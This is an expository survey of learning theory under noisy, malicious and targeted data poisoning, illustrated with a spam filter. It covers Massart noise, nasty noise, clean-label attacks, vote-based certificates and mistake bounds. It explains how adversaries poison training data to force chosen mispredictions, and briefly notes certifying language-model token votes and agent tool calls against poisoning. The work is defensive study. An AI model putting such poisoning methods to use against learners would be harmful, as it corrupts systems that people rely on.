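ERM is easy for the counting filter, which can tally its votes in one pass. No fast method is known for some other classes, such as monotone conjunctions, which are rules that call a message spam if it has every feature on some list. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the list with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

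The proof turns the vertex cover problem, which is known to be hard, into a training set for the filter. Given a map of n junctions joined by roads, the problem asks for the smallest set of junctions that touches every road. The training set uses one feature per junction. For each junction, it contains one message labelled spam that has every feature except that junction's. For each road, it contains n + 1 copies of a message labelled wanted that lacks only the features of the junctions at the road's two ends.

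A list of k features disagrees with exactly k of the spam-labelled messages, because each listed feature is missing from a different one. The list gets a road's message right only if it includes at least one of the road's two ends. Getting a road wrong adds n + 1 disagreements, more than listing every feature would. The list with the fewest disagreements is therefore the smallest set of junctions that covers all the roads.

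This rules out a fast ERM for arbitrary labels, but a learner can often avoid ERM. With random flips, it can judge each feature separately by estimating how often real spam lacks it. The algebra is the same as before:

share lacking the feature and labelled spam = η × (share lacking it) + (1 − 2η) × (share lacking it and really spam).

Suppose 30% of mail has no link and the noise rate η is 10%. If 3% of mail has no link but is labeled spam, noise accounts for all of it, and the learner keeps "contains a link" on the list. If 7% does, then (7 − 3)/0.8 = 5% of mail is real spam without a link, and the learner removes the feature. The learner makes twenty such estimates instead of searching through about a million lists.

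Learners that use only such averages are called statistical query algorithms. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient learners can be rewritten in this form, and they then tolerate random flips at any rate below 1/2. The notable exception is parity rules, which classify a message as spam if it has an odd number of the features on a list. A learner can find the list quickly from clean labels. With random flips, a learner with unlimited time can still find it, but the problem is widely believed to be intractable in practice, and cryptographers rely on that belief.

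### Filters that add up points

Many filters use a rule called a halfspace, which gives each feature a number of points and blocks a message if the total passes a limit. Efficient methods for learning halfspaces from clean labels have existed for decades, but learning them with Massart noise proved harder. Sloan asked in 1988 whether anyone could efficiently learn even a simple special case with this noise, rules that flag a message if it has at least one feature on a list. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), until shortly before it appeared, nobody knew an efficient method that could guarantee even 49% error for halfspaces with the cap set at 1%.

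*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm that works for any distribution of inputs. Its error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most the cap on the flip rate plus ε. If users flip 10% of labels on all mail, the target rule disagrees with 10% of the labels, so a learned rule that does almost as well must be close to the target. If they instead flip 10% of labels on one message in a hundred and none on the rest, only one label in a thousand is wrong. The guarantee still allows the learned rule to disagree with 10% of the labels, and nearly all of those disagreements may be real mistakes.

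So an adversary can make an efficient learner's guarantee worse by leaving most labels alone. All known efficient algorithms share this weakness. They can be written as statistical query algorithms, and Nasser and Tiegel (2022) proved in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* that no efficient algorithm of that kind can guarantee an error below the cap, even when an overwhelming majority of examples are free of noise. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved a slightly weaker limit, a constant fraction of the cap, for every polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof assumes that Learning with Errors, the problem of solving linear equations that contain small random errors, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

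Later work has mostly reduced the amount of data needed. Fewer examples are enough if no message's total lies within some margin γ of the limit. For this case, *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) reached the cap plus ε with about 1/(εγ)² examples. An earlier efficient algorithm needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³), according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025). A learner with unlimited computing time needs about 1/((1 − 2η)γ²ε) and gets within ε of the best possible disagreement. With γ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and η = 10%, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the newer algorithm needs 40,000 examples, the earlier one 80 million, and the learner with unlimited computing time 2,500.

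Another way around the hardness is to assume that the inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) points out that learners relying on such an assumption have no guarantee if it is false. The paper studies learners that test the data first and may return no answer. A mail filter would have good reason to run such a test, because spammers choose what they send.

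### Making an ordinary learner tolerate malicious noise

When the adversary can replace whole messages, efficient learners fall further short of the highest corruption rate that any learner could tolerate. Kearns and Li showed that an efficient learner for conjunctions that outputs a conjunction and comes close to that rate would improve on the best known approximation for set cover, a classic optimisation problem. But they also found a general method that gives any efficient learner some protection.

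Suppose the learner needs m clean examples. If the corruption rate is far below 1/m, a training set will usually contain no corrupted examples, and the learner can ignore the problem. Kearns and Li's method raises the tolerable rate to the order of (log m)/m by running the learner many times on fresh data, until one run happens to draw only clean examples.

If a training set has m = 1,000 examples and the corruption rate is (ln 1,000)/1,000, or 0.69%, the set is entirely clean with probability 0.9931^1,000, about one in a thousand. Suppose the learner succeeds on half of the clean sets. Then about 9,400 runs give a 99% chance of at least one good rule. The method tests all the rules on a further sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. That sample is corrupted at the same rate, but this barely changes the counts. If the target error is at least eight times the corruption rate,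 a good rule still has fewer disagreements than every bad one.

The method uses more than nine million messages to tolerate seven times the corruption rate of 1/m. It can't tolerate much more, because at a corruption rate of 2% only about one run in 600 million would be free of corruption. For conjunctions over 1,000 features and a target error of 5%, it tolerates a corruption rate on the order of 0.05%, whereas fixed-label learning becomes impossible only at 4.8%.

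### Malicious and nasty noise for efficient learners

An adversary who picks which examples to replace (nasty noise) can force a larger error than one who gets a random selection (malicious noise). Blanc and colleagues found that this choice does not also make learning computationally harder when the learner must cope with any distribution of inputs. Every class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is then efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same noise rate, apart from the increase in error described earlier.

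The proof separates two advantages of the nasty adversary. First, it can delete honest examples of its choice. Deleting some kinds of mail has the same effect as changing the mix of incoming mail, so a learner that works for every mix already copes with it. Second, the adversary sees the whole training set before it acts. To counter this, the learner collects a much larger set and trains on a random part of it, which the adversary cannot predict.

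This makes Kearns and Li's method work against nasty noise as well, but it is efficient only in the theoretical sense. The larger set grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a learner that needed 1,000 examples would need on the order of a trillion, before counting other factors.

If the distribution is fixed and known, nasty noise can be much harder for efficient learners to handle than malicious noise. For any factor r, Blanc and colleagues construct a class that an efficient learner can learn to high accuracy under malicious noise at some rate η, while no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

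In this construction, some inputs reveal the bits of a secret codeword, each many times over, and the labels of the other inputs look random to anyone without the key derived from that codeword. Only a small share of the codeword's bits are 1, so the nasty adversary can replace every example that shows a 1 with one that shows a 0. The learner then receives only zeros, whatever the codeword was. A malicious adversary can't remove the honest examples and can only add contradictory ones. When a bit appears with both values, the learner can detect the tampering. It uses the remaining bits to work out a short list of possible codewords, then tests the corresponding keys on the other labels.

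This learner succeeds because it uses contradictions as evidence. Many algorithms instead let contradictory examples cancel. In a spam filter that works this way, a "spam" and a "not spam" report on the same message leave its score unchanged. For these algorithms, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two, because a malicious adversary can imitate one replacement with two examples, one to cancel the honest example and one to add the false one. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at 10%, it can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below 5% on the same distribution.

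Blanc and colleagues prove that the factor of two cannot be improved, again assuming one-way functions exist. They built the class with the larger gap specifically for the proof. It is an open question whether cancelling contradictory reports hurts a learner at all on a class that arises naturally.

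## When the teacher wants one particular prediction to be wrong

A spammer may care only about getting one particular message past the filter. The guarantees described so far offer little protection against this, because they limit how much mail the filter misclassifies but not which mail. The spammer can also aim every false label at that message.

Under targeted poisoning, the training set and one test case both come unaltered from the usual source. The adversary sees both, then replaces up to a fraction η of the training examples with anything it likes. The learner trains on the result without knowing which test case is the target, and the adversary wins if the learned rule mislabels that case. Error now means the probability that the adversary can win. For a mail filter, an error of 10% means that an adversary could get one message in ten mislabeled by targeting it, not that the filter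 mislabels a tenth of its mail.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) formalised this model in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* and proved that any PAC-learnable class remains learnable as long as η, the adversary's share of the training data, shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. This fits a spammer with a fixed number of accounts and a filter that receives ever more mail. If the spammer's share stays constant, some error remains, and its size depends on the VC dimension d.

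### Why the error grows with d

If ten messages each make up a tenth of the training mail, an adversary that can corrupt η = 0.1% of the training set can corrupt 1% of one message's examples by targeting only that message. With d equally common, independent inputs, the local corruption rate is dη.

When a perfect rule exists, making 1% of a frequent message's labels false does no harm, because the other 99% are correct. The adversary does better with rare messages. Suppose the class can label ten messages in every possible way. Nine of them are rare, each making up just under 0.2% of mail, and the tenth makes up the rest. Flipping half the labels on one rare message changes just under 0.1% of the training set and leaves that message's labels evenly split. The labels on the other messages give no information about the correct one, so the learner has to guess.

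An adversary that doesn't know the test case can do this to only one rare message, so a learner that tosses a coin on that message has an error of 0.1%. A targeted adversary first sees which message arrives, so it can do this to any of the nine, and the error is 0.9%.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that the lowest possible error is of order dη whenever a perfect rule exists. Their learner splits the training set into parts, trains one model on each part and takes a majority vote. For example, if d = 10, η = 0.1% and the training set has 100,000 messages, the adversary can alter 100 messages and the learner makes 700 parts of about 143 messages each.

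1. A known algorithm has an average error of at most d/(n + 1) after n honest examples, which is 7% here.
2. If 7% of the votes are wrong on average, a sixth or more can be wrong on at most 42% of messages.
3. On all other messages, fewer than a sixth of the honest models are wrong. The adversary can reach at most 100 of the 700 models, another seventh, so the majority is still right.

The adversary can therefore win on at most 42% of messages. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise this constant. With 400 parts of 250 messages, the same steps give a bound of 16%. Larger parts make each model more accurate, but they leave fewer models to vote, so the adversary can affect a larger share of them.

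### When no rule is perfect

Users disagree about some messages, such as a newsletter that half of them want, so no rule can match every label. Theorists therefore compare the learner's error with that of the best rule in the class and call the difference excess error. A mistake now means predicting a different label from the one this particular test case carries.

Suppose a million training messages consist of ten newsletters, with about 100,000 labeled copies of each, and half the users call each newsletter spam. Each newsletter will typically have within a few hundred of 50,000 spam labels, so the adversary, which can alter 1,000 labels, can almost always reverse the majority. It looks at the test case's label and makes the filter predict the opposite. The filter's error is close to 100%, although always giving the same answer would have been wrong only half the time.

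More data would make the attack easier, because the adversary's budget grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the random gap between the two counts grows only with the square root of that number.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has this weakness. Suppose a learner answers correctly when the true share of spam labels on a message is 0 or 100%. As the share rises from 0 to 100%, the probability that the learner answers "spam" rises continuously from 0 to 1, so at some share in between it is equally likely to give either answer. A theorem of Talagrand's then implies that, for almost every training set of m labels drawn at that share, changing about √m of them, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to flip the answer. A learner that gets the two extremes wrong is even easier to beat.

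So no deterministic learner can guarantee an error close to the best rule's. A deterministic learner can still guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of the best rule's, plus a term of order dη. Hanneke and colleagues showed that the multiple must be at least 2. This guarantee is useless for the newsletters, where the best rule is wrong half the time, but useful if the best rule is wrong on one message in a thousand.

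### How random answers help

A learner can defend itself by using less data. Suppose the filter picks 100 of a newsletter's labels at random and follows their majority. On average one of the 100 is false, and it changes the result only if the vote is nearly tied, so the filter's error rises from 50% to about 58%. With 10,000 labels, about 100 would be false, and the error would be about 98%.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that randomised learners can keep the excess error to the order of √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better. The square root comes from a problem they call the poisoned coin, in which the training data are coin tosses and the learner must predict one more toss, which the adversary has already seen.

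For one newsletter, the coin's bias is the true share of users who call it spam. The adversary can alter 1% of its labels. Consider how often the learner answers "spam" as the share of spam labels changes:

1. At a share of 60%, answering "wanted" adds 20 percentage points of error. To keep its excess error below 5 points without any attack, the learner must answer "spam" at least 75% of the time. At a share of 40%, it must answer "spam" at most 25% of the time.
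2. Between 40% and 60%, its probability of answering "spam" therefore rises by at least 50 points. If we divide this range into ten steps of two points each, the probability rises by at least 5 points over one of them.
3. The adversary chooses a newsletter whose true share is in the middle of that step. If the test label is "spam", it lowers the share in the training data by one point. If the test label is "wanted", it raises the share by one point.

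The learner now answers "spam" at least 5 points less often when that answer is right than when it is wrong, which adds at least 2.5 points of error. The attack has less effect on a learner that changes its answer more gradually, but such a learner is uncertain about a wider range of newsletters. Uncertainty over a range of width w adds error in proportion to w, and the attack adds error in proportion to dη/w. The two balance when w is about √(dη).

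Chornomaz and colleagues draw the ten newsletters' true shares independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner, so a learner cannot infer one newsletter's share from the other nine. They also show that, for any learner, there is a single source of mail on which the adversary can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many training set sizes, so collecting more data does not eventually solve the problem.

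### Favouring good rules without always picking the best

Small random samples work for a single newsletter, but with a richer class, a few altered examples in a small sample might change the learned rule completely. Chornomaz and colleagues instead pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−t × training error), where t = √(ln|H|/η)

and |H| is the number of rules in the class. The method comes from differential privacy, which aims to keep any one person's data from having much effect on a program's output.

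The class that labels ten newsletters in every possible way has 1,024 rules. With η = 0.1%, t is about 83, so a rule whose training error is one point lower is 2.3 times as likely to be picked. The adversary can change each rule's training error by at most 0.1 points, which changes the probability of picking any rule by a factor of at most e^(2tη), or 1.18. The probability that the filter calls a given message spam therefore changes by at most about 8.3 points. Sometimes picking a rule other than the best adds at most ln|H|/t to the error, another 8.3 points. With plenty of data, the total excess error is at most 17 points.

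Raising t makes the learner more accurate but easier for the teacher to manipulate, and the formula for t balances these effects. For an infinite class, the learner first takes a small random sample of messages and keeps one rule for each way the class can label them. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, about 50 messages are enough, and usually none of them has been altered.

It seems that an adversary who could see the learner's random bits in advance would defeat this method, because it would know which 100 labels the filter would use and could rewrite every one of them. Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this problem by using the randomness differently. The learner works out the probability p that its random procedure would call the message spam, draws a number r between 0 and 1, and answers "spam" if r is at most p.

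Suppose p is 0.50 on honest data and the adversary can lower it to 0.42. That changes the answer only if r falls between 0.42 and 0.50, which happens 8% of the time. Seeing r tells the adversary whether its attack will work, but does not make it work more often. This guarantee holds because the learner draws r independently of the source of mail. A deterministic learner is like one that always uses r = 0.5, so an adversary can choose a source for which p is almost exactly 0.5, where a small change in p flips the answer.

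For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, dη is 1% and √(dη) is 10%. These are only orders of magnitude and omit large constants. When a perfect rule exists, the worst-case error is between the 0.9% of the rare-message example and the 16% from voting. When none exists, Chornomaz and colleagues' general lower bound is √(dη)/36, or 0.3 percentage points, and their general upper bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%. How the two quantities shrink is more informative. If the adversary controls a hundredth as much data, dη falls by a factor of 100 but √(dη) by only a factor of 10.

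### Certificates for single predictions

These bounds describe the worst case over all mail, but voting can also show how secure the answer is for a single message. Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 700 to 300 that a message is spam. Each altered example can switch at most one model's vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 199 switches the vote is 501 to 499, and after 200 it is tied. The answer is therefore guaranteed to survive any 199 alterations, or 200 if ties are resolved as "spam". If the vote were 510 to 490, the answer would be guaranteed to survive only nine alterations without that tie rule.

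This guarantee doesn't depend on detecting tampering. If an adversary altered at most 199 examples, the filter would have given the same answer when trained on the honest data. The limit of 199 also covers added messages, even correctly labeled ones, provided that the filter assigns each message to a part based only on that message's content, so that adding one does not move the others. Rewriting a message counts as two alterations, because it may remove the message from one part and add it to another.

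*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to other kinds of data. The theorem requires only a limit on how many parts each alteration can affect. A mail provider could put all of a user's reports into the same part, and then 199 dishonest users could not overturn the 700 to 300 vote, however many reports each filed. A spammer who bought 200 accounts still might.

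A vote among k models can certify at most k/2 alterations, which favours splitting the training data into many small parts. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, Gosch and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels, using 1,000 parts. Half the test images therefore receive a correct answer that no set of 392 false labels could change. There are 50,000 training images, so 392 is about 0.8% of the labels, and each model sees only 50 labelled images. So few labels are enough because the method assumes that the images themselves are genuine and learns general visual features from all of them without labels.

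Labels are often too scarce to split among many models. Cora-ML is a network of 2,810 scientific papers in seven subject areas, linked by citations. When Gosch and colleagues split its labels into 80 parts, accuracy dropped from 79% to about 40%. They raised it to 70–80% by letting each model guess labels for more papers from the citation links and then train on its own guesses. This method relies on papers mostly citing others in the same area.

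Another way to improve certificates is to drop the assumption that one false label can switch a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, then finds the fewest that could switch enough models to change the answer. Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3. The ordinary certificate covers only one false label, since switching two models produces a tie. If each of the seven takes at least 60 false labels to switch, a tie takes at least 120, so the answer survives 119.

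This method can work better with fewer parts. The table gives the number of false labels at which half of the correctly classified test images are still classified correctly.

| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) |

The CIFAR-10 figures are still below the 392 from ordinary voting, which used different models. But a single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 false labels, or 2% of the training set, whereas ordinary voting with 1,000 parts cannot certify more than 500. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks and approximates real ones more closely as their width increases.

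In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have multiple language models vote on the next token (a word or part of a word). They distinguish between changing an answer at all and forcing a particular harmful one. Suppose 100 models give three tokens 60, 30 and 10 votes. Fifteen altered examples, each switching one model's vote, could bring the second token level with the first, but a harmful token with no votes would need 30. They certified an agent's calls to outside tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. The main drawback is that every model has to run for each answer.

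### Certifying that an answer is correct

A vote certificate shows that an answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong, as with a filter that calls everything spam. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) defines a stronger guarantee. The learner outputs a label and a corruption rate η, and the label is certain to be correct if the adversary altered at most a fraction η of the training examples and the target is in the hypothesis class.

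The threshold filter shows how a learner can provide such a guarantee. Suppose an adversary altered at most five examples. The true cut-off then contradicts at most five training examples, so the filter can list every cut-off that contradicts five or fewer, and the true one will be among them. If they all lie between 0.62 and 0.66, a message that scores 0.80 is certainly spam and one that scores 0.30 is certainly wanted. The filter can't certify either label for a message that scores 0.64. Unlike a vote certificate, this guarantee holds only if the target is in the learner's class, which here means it must be a threshold rule.

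## When every label is true but the teacher chooses the examples

A teacher can mislead a learner with only true labels by choosing which examples the learner sees. The harm depends on whether the teacher supplies all the examples or only adds some to a random sample.

Suppose the teacher supplies all of them, spam scores have two decimals, and the true cut-off is 0.62. A helpful teacher shows one wanted message that scores 0.61 and one spam message that scores 0.62. Only one cut-off fits both, so the learner has finished. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs for the hardest target in it, and for thresholds it is two. (If scores can take any value between 0 and 1, two examples can't single out the cut-off, but they can narrow it to as small a range as the teacher likes.)

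A class with a low VC dimension can still be hard to teach. Suppose at most one of 1,000 senders is a spammer. No rule in this class flags two senders, so the VC dimension is 1. One example is enough to identify the spammer if there is one, but if there is none, even a helpful teacher must show mail from all 1,000 senders, because any sender left out could still be the spammer.

A hostile teacher can send the same spam message, with a score of 0.99, forever. Every label is true, but the learner never finds out where below 0.99 the cut-off lies, so no number of examples guarantees a low error. Theorists therefore have the learner predict each message's label before it sees the true one, and they prove a limit on the total number of wrong predictions. The repeated message can then cause at most one mistake.

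### How many mistakes a hostile teacher can force

The halving algorithm keeps a list of the rules that fit every label so far and predicts by majority vote among them. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the rules on the list were wrong, and the learner deletes them. The target always stays on the list, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, whichever examples the teacher chooses. This bound is 9 mistakes for a filter with 1,000 possible cut-offs, and 31 for the twenty-feature filter with 3.5 billion rules.

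Having many possible rules doesn't always make learning hard. The twenty-feature filter can start by calling every message wanted. Its first mistake is a spam message, and it then calls a message spam only if it matches that one on all twenty features. Each later mistake is a spam message that fails at least one of these requirements, and the filter drops every requirement the message fails. It therefore makes at most 21 mistakes, and it doesn't have to go through billions of rules.

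The exact number for any class is its Littlestone dimension. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) defines it with a tree of messages. The teacher sends the message at the top, goes left or right depending on that message's label, and then sends the next message. Every path down the tree must fit some rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind.

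A teacher can force that many mistakes by always taking the branch that contradicts the learner's prediction. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) credits Littlestone with this 1988 argument and with an algorithm that never makes more mistakes than that. For each new message, the algorithm splits the surviving rules into those that answer "spam" and those that answer "wanted", and predicts the answer of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their trees under the new message would give a tree one level deeper than that dimension allows. So every mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving set by at least one.

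An infinite class can have a small Littlestone dimension. If exactly one score between 0 and 1 marks spam, a learner that starts by calling every message wanted makes at most one mistake, because that mistake reveals the score. Thresholds are harder to learn. With c possible cut-offs, the teacher's best message splits the remaining ones as evenly as possible. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) uses this recursion to show that the dimension is log₂ c, rounded down, so halving is optimal here. With a million cut-offs, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

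If the cut-off can be any number between 0 and 1, the teacher can force any number of mistakes. The teacher first sends a message that scores 0.5. If the filter calls it spam, the teacher answers "wanted", which puts the cut-off above 0.5, and sends 0.75 next. If the filter calls it wanted, the teacher answers "spam" and sends 0.25. After twenty messages chosen this way, the filter has made twenty mistakes, and the cut-off could still be anywhere in a range about a millionth wide. All twenty labels are true for any cut-off in that range. A teacher who has to fix the cut-off in advance can force the same mistakes if the teacher can predict the filter's answers.

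Ninety random honest messages were enough for the same class because random mail rarely falls in a range a millionth wide, so it hardly matters that the filter can't reliably classify messages there. A hostile teacher can send every message in that range. A finite mistake bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so a teacher can behave well for a year and then force all nine or nineteen.

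### Teachers who answer with counterexamples

A learner can also propose a complete rule and ask what is wrong with it. The teacher either confirms the rule or returns a counterexample, which is a message the rule mislabels, along with its true label. Angluin introduced these "equivalence queries" in 1988. If the learner may propose any rule, a teacher who chooses counterexamples with hostile intent can't force more wrong proposals than it could force mistakes in the prediction game. The learner proposes the majority vote of the rules that fit every label so far, and each counterexample eliminates at least half of them.

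The learner is worse off if its guesses must come from the class. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 senders is a spammer and the learner has to name one each time. It names sender 7, and a hostile teacher replies that mail from sender 7 is wanted. The reply is true but rules out only one sender, so the learner may need 999 counterexamples. A learner that could propose "nobody is a spammer" would need only one, because the only counterexample to that rule is a message from the spammer.

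Random counterexamples remove most of this handicap. The teacher draws from the usual source of mail until it finds a message that the guess mislabels. If the learner names sender 7 and the spammer is sender 3, the counterexample must be one of their two messages. If the learner always names the remaining sender with the least mail, the spammer's message is at least as likely to appear as the other one, so the learner needs at most two counterexamples on average. Angluin and Dohrn showed in 2017 that for any finite class H, a learner restricted to guesses from the class needs only on the order of log|H| random counterexamples on average.

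### True messages in an honest sample

Real teachers rarely control all of a spam filter's training data. More often, a spammer adds mail to a training set that comes mostly from other people, and the filter's users label the spammer's mail correctly. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting when the attacker wants one particular test message mislabelled. The attacker knows the honest training set, the correct labelling rule and the test message. It can add any number of correctly labelled examples but can't remove or change existing ones. A message is attackable if some set of additions makes the learner mislabel it, and the attackable rate is the share of honest mail that is attackable.

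Suppose the filter blocks scores between two limits, but no score actually marks spam. The nine honest messages score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and all are wanted. One learner blocks the widest range that fits the data, which here is one of the ten equal gaps the messages leave. If scores are spread evenly, its error is 10%.

To get a message with a score of 0.34 blocked, an attacker adds one wanted message in the middle of each of the nine gaps that don't contain 0.34. The gap from 0.3 to 0.4 is now the widest, so the filter blocks the message. The same method works for any score that is not already in the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%. The error is still 10% because the filter blocks just one gap, so an ordinary accuracy test would show nothing unusual.

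A learner that blocks the narrowest range that fits the data is safe. It blocks every score from the lowest reported spam score to the highest, and blocks nothing if there are no spam reports. The true range contains all the spam, so this learner never blocks wanted mail. Its only mistake is to let through some spam just inside the true limits. Adding spam can widen the blocked range, but never past the true limits, and adding wanted mail changes nothing. The attackable rate therefore equals the ordinary error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m for m honest messages, up to a logarithmic factor.

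Both learners are forms of ERM that make no mistakes on the training set, and they differ only in how they choose among the rules that fit. For some classes, such as cut-offs on a spam score, that choice doesn't matter much. The cut-offs that fit a set of correctly labelled messages all lie between the highest wanted score and the lowest spam score. Only a message in that gap is attackable, and adding more correctly labelled messages can only shrink the gap.

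### Linear rules and limited budgets

Filters that add up points, known as linear rules, are much harder to protect. Blum and colleagues proved that when there are two or more features, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate for these rules, however much honest data it has.

The geometry suggests why. If messages lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. So even if an attacker supplies true labels everywhere except near the test message, the learner can't deduce that message's label. It has to rely on a default, and the theorem implies that no default works for every target and every source of mail.

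The guarantee becomes possible if no honest message lies within some margin γ of the line, but the learner that Blum and colleagues propose for n features needs on the order of n(2/γ)ⁿ log(2/γ) examples. For twenty features and a margin of 0.5, that is about 30 trillion. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in n. For two features, another of their algorithms needs only about log(1/γ) log log(1/γ) examples.

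The support vector machine, a standard method that picks the line with the widest margin on the training data, needs exponentially many examples even if the true margin is large and the attacker may add only one message. It is one of the best learners for linear rules on honest data, so good accuracy on such data does not show that a method can resist this attack.

Most of these results let the attacker add any number of examples. If it can add at most t, then on the order of dt/ε honest examples are enough to keep the attackable rate below ε for any class with VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many. The formula comes from the vote among separately trained models that also defends against targeted false labels. Each added message reaches at most one model, so the number of models has to grow in proportion to t, and each model needs on the order of d/ε honest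 messages. For example, if the attacker can add five messages, the filter blocks messages with scores between two limits (d = 2), and ε is 5%, then about 3,600 honest messages are enough, split among 30 models with about 119 each.

Solving the formula for the attackable rate gives order dt/m for m messages with t additions. False labels gave the same order, dη, where η was the adversary's share of the training set. So for the most vulnerable classes, t correctly labeled examples chosen by an attacker can do about as much damage as t mislabeled ones.

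Blum and colleagues also cite 2018 experiments by Shafahi and colleagues on neural networks that classify photographs. An attacker who knew the model and the test image could usually get that image misclassified by adding correctly labelled images to the training set. As in the interval example, the overall error rate hardly changed.

### When the teacher cannot see the test message

An attacker with no particular message in mind may still want to raise the filter's overall error. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) give this adversary the n honest examples and let it add correctly labeled ones. They call it a monotone adversary because it can only add correct information. The filter is then tested on a fresh honest message that the adversary has not seen.

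ERM keeps its usual guarantee. The twenty-feature filter needed 532 honest messages for an error below 5% with 99% confidence, because a worse rule would almost certainly disagree with at least one of them. If an adversary adds a million correctly labeled messages, the rule ERM picks still agrees with all 532, so the same argument applies. For a class with VC dimension d, the expected error is at most of order d log(n/d)/n, whatever the adversary adds.

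Without an adversary, the best learners improve on ERM's bound and reach d/n. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, d/n is 0.01% and ERM's bound is 0.09%. Larsen and colleagues showed that every learner then known to reach d/n loses this advantage when an adversary adds correctly labeled examples.

One of them, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, can fail almost completely. Its guarantee comes from a leave-one-out argument. If we hide each label in turn in any set of n + 1 correctly labelled messages, and the algorithm predicts it from the others, it makes at most d mistakes. If the training messages and the test message all come from the same source, the test message is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the chance of error is at most d/(n + 1).

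A contrived version of the algorithm shows how added examples break this. Suppose at most one of a huge number of senders is a spammer, and senders come in pairs, such as two addresses at the same company. The filter flags a message if all the other messages are wanted and its sender is the only one whose partner is absent. At most one message in any set can meet this condition, so the guarantee holds. Now suppose nobody is actually a spammer. The adversary looks at the n honest messages and adds one wanted message from each sender's partner. Every sender in the training set then has a partner there, but a fresh message almost always comes from someone who doesn't, so the filter flags nearly every new message. The algorithm still errs on only one of the 2n + 1 messages, but that one is always the test message.

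Larsen and colleagues prove that the algorithm can have an expected error of 1/4 on a class with d = 1 when the adversary adds as many messages as there are honest ones. If the adversary must choose its additions before seeing the honest sample, the algorithm keeps its error of order d/n.

Learners that take a majority vote among ERM rules are harmed less. Their error can rise to d log(n/d)/n, the same order as plain ERM, with only a constant number of added examples. This is because the known optimal voting learners train each rule on a large share of the data, so one added example can end up in many of the training subsets.

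Larsen and colleagues left open whether some other learner could achieve d/n. According to Johny's *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026), Mehrotra proved in August 2026 that for any d of at least 2 there are classes on which no learner can, so the logarithmic factor is unavoidable in general. For d = 1, the best rate is still 1/n.

Roughly, the proof uses a source with somewhat fewer distinct messages than the sample has examples. If 2,000 messages are equally common and the honest sample has 10,000 examples, about 13 messages will be missing by chance. The adversary adds true examples until the training set would look the same under two targets that disagree about one missing message. That message makes up 0.05% of mail, and the learner can only guess its label, which adds an average error of 0.025%. For this sample, 1/n is 0.01%, and the ratio of the added error to 1/n grows with log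 n.

So the damage to overall accuracy is small, and a provider that runs ERM already has nearly the best possible protection. A spammer who wants to get one message through is a more serious problem.

### Learners that true additions cannot hurt

Johny asks which learners escape even the logarithmic penalty, and gives a sufficient condition. A learner is insertion-stable if it ignores the order of the examples and if adding correctly labelled ones can only shrink the set of messages it gets wrong. For such a learner, the error after any additions is never higher than the error on the honest sample alone. The proof takes three steps:

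1. The honest sample plus the additions is a larger training set in which every label is still true.
2. By insertion-stability, every message the learner gets wrong after training on the larger set is one it would also have got wrong after training on the honest sample.
3. A smaller set of messages has a smaller probability, or at most an equal one, so the error can't have risen.

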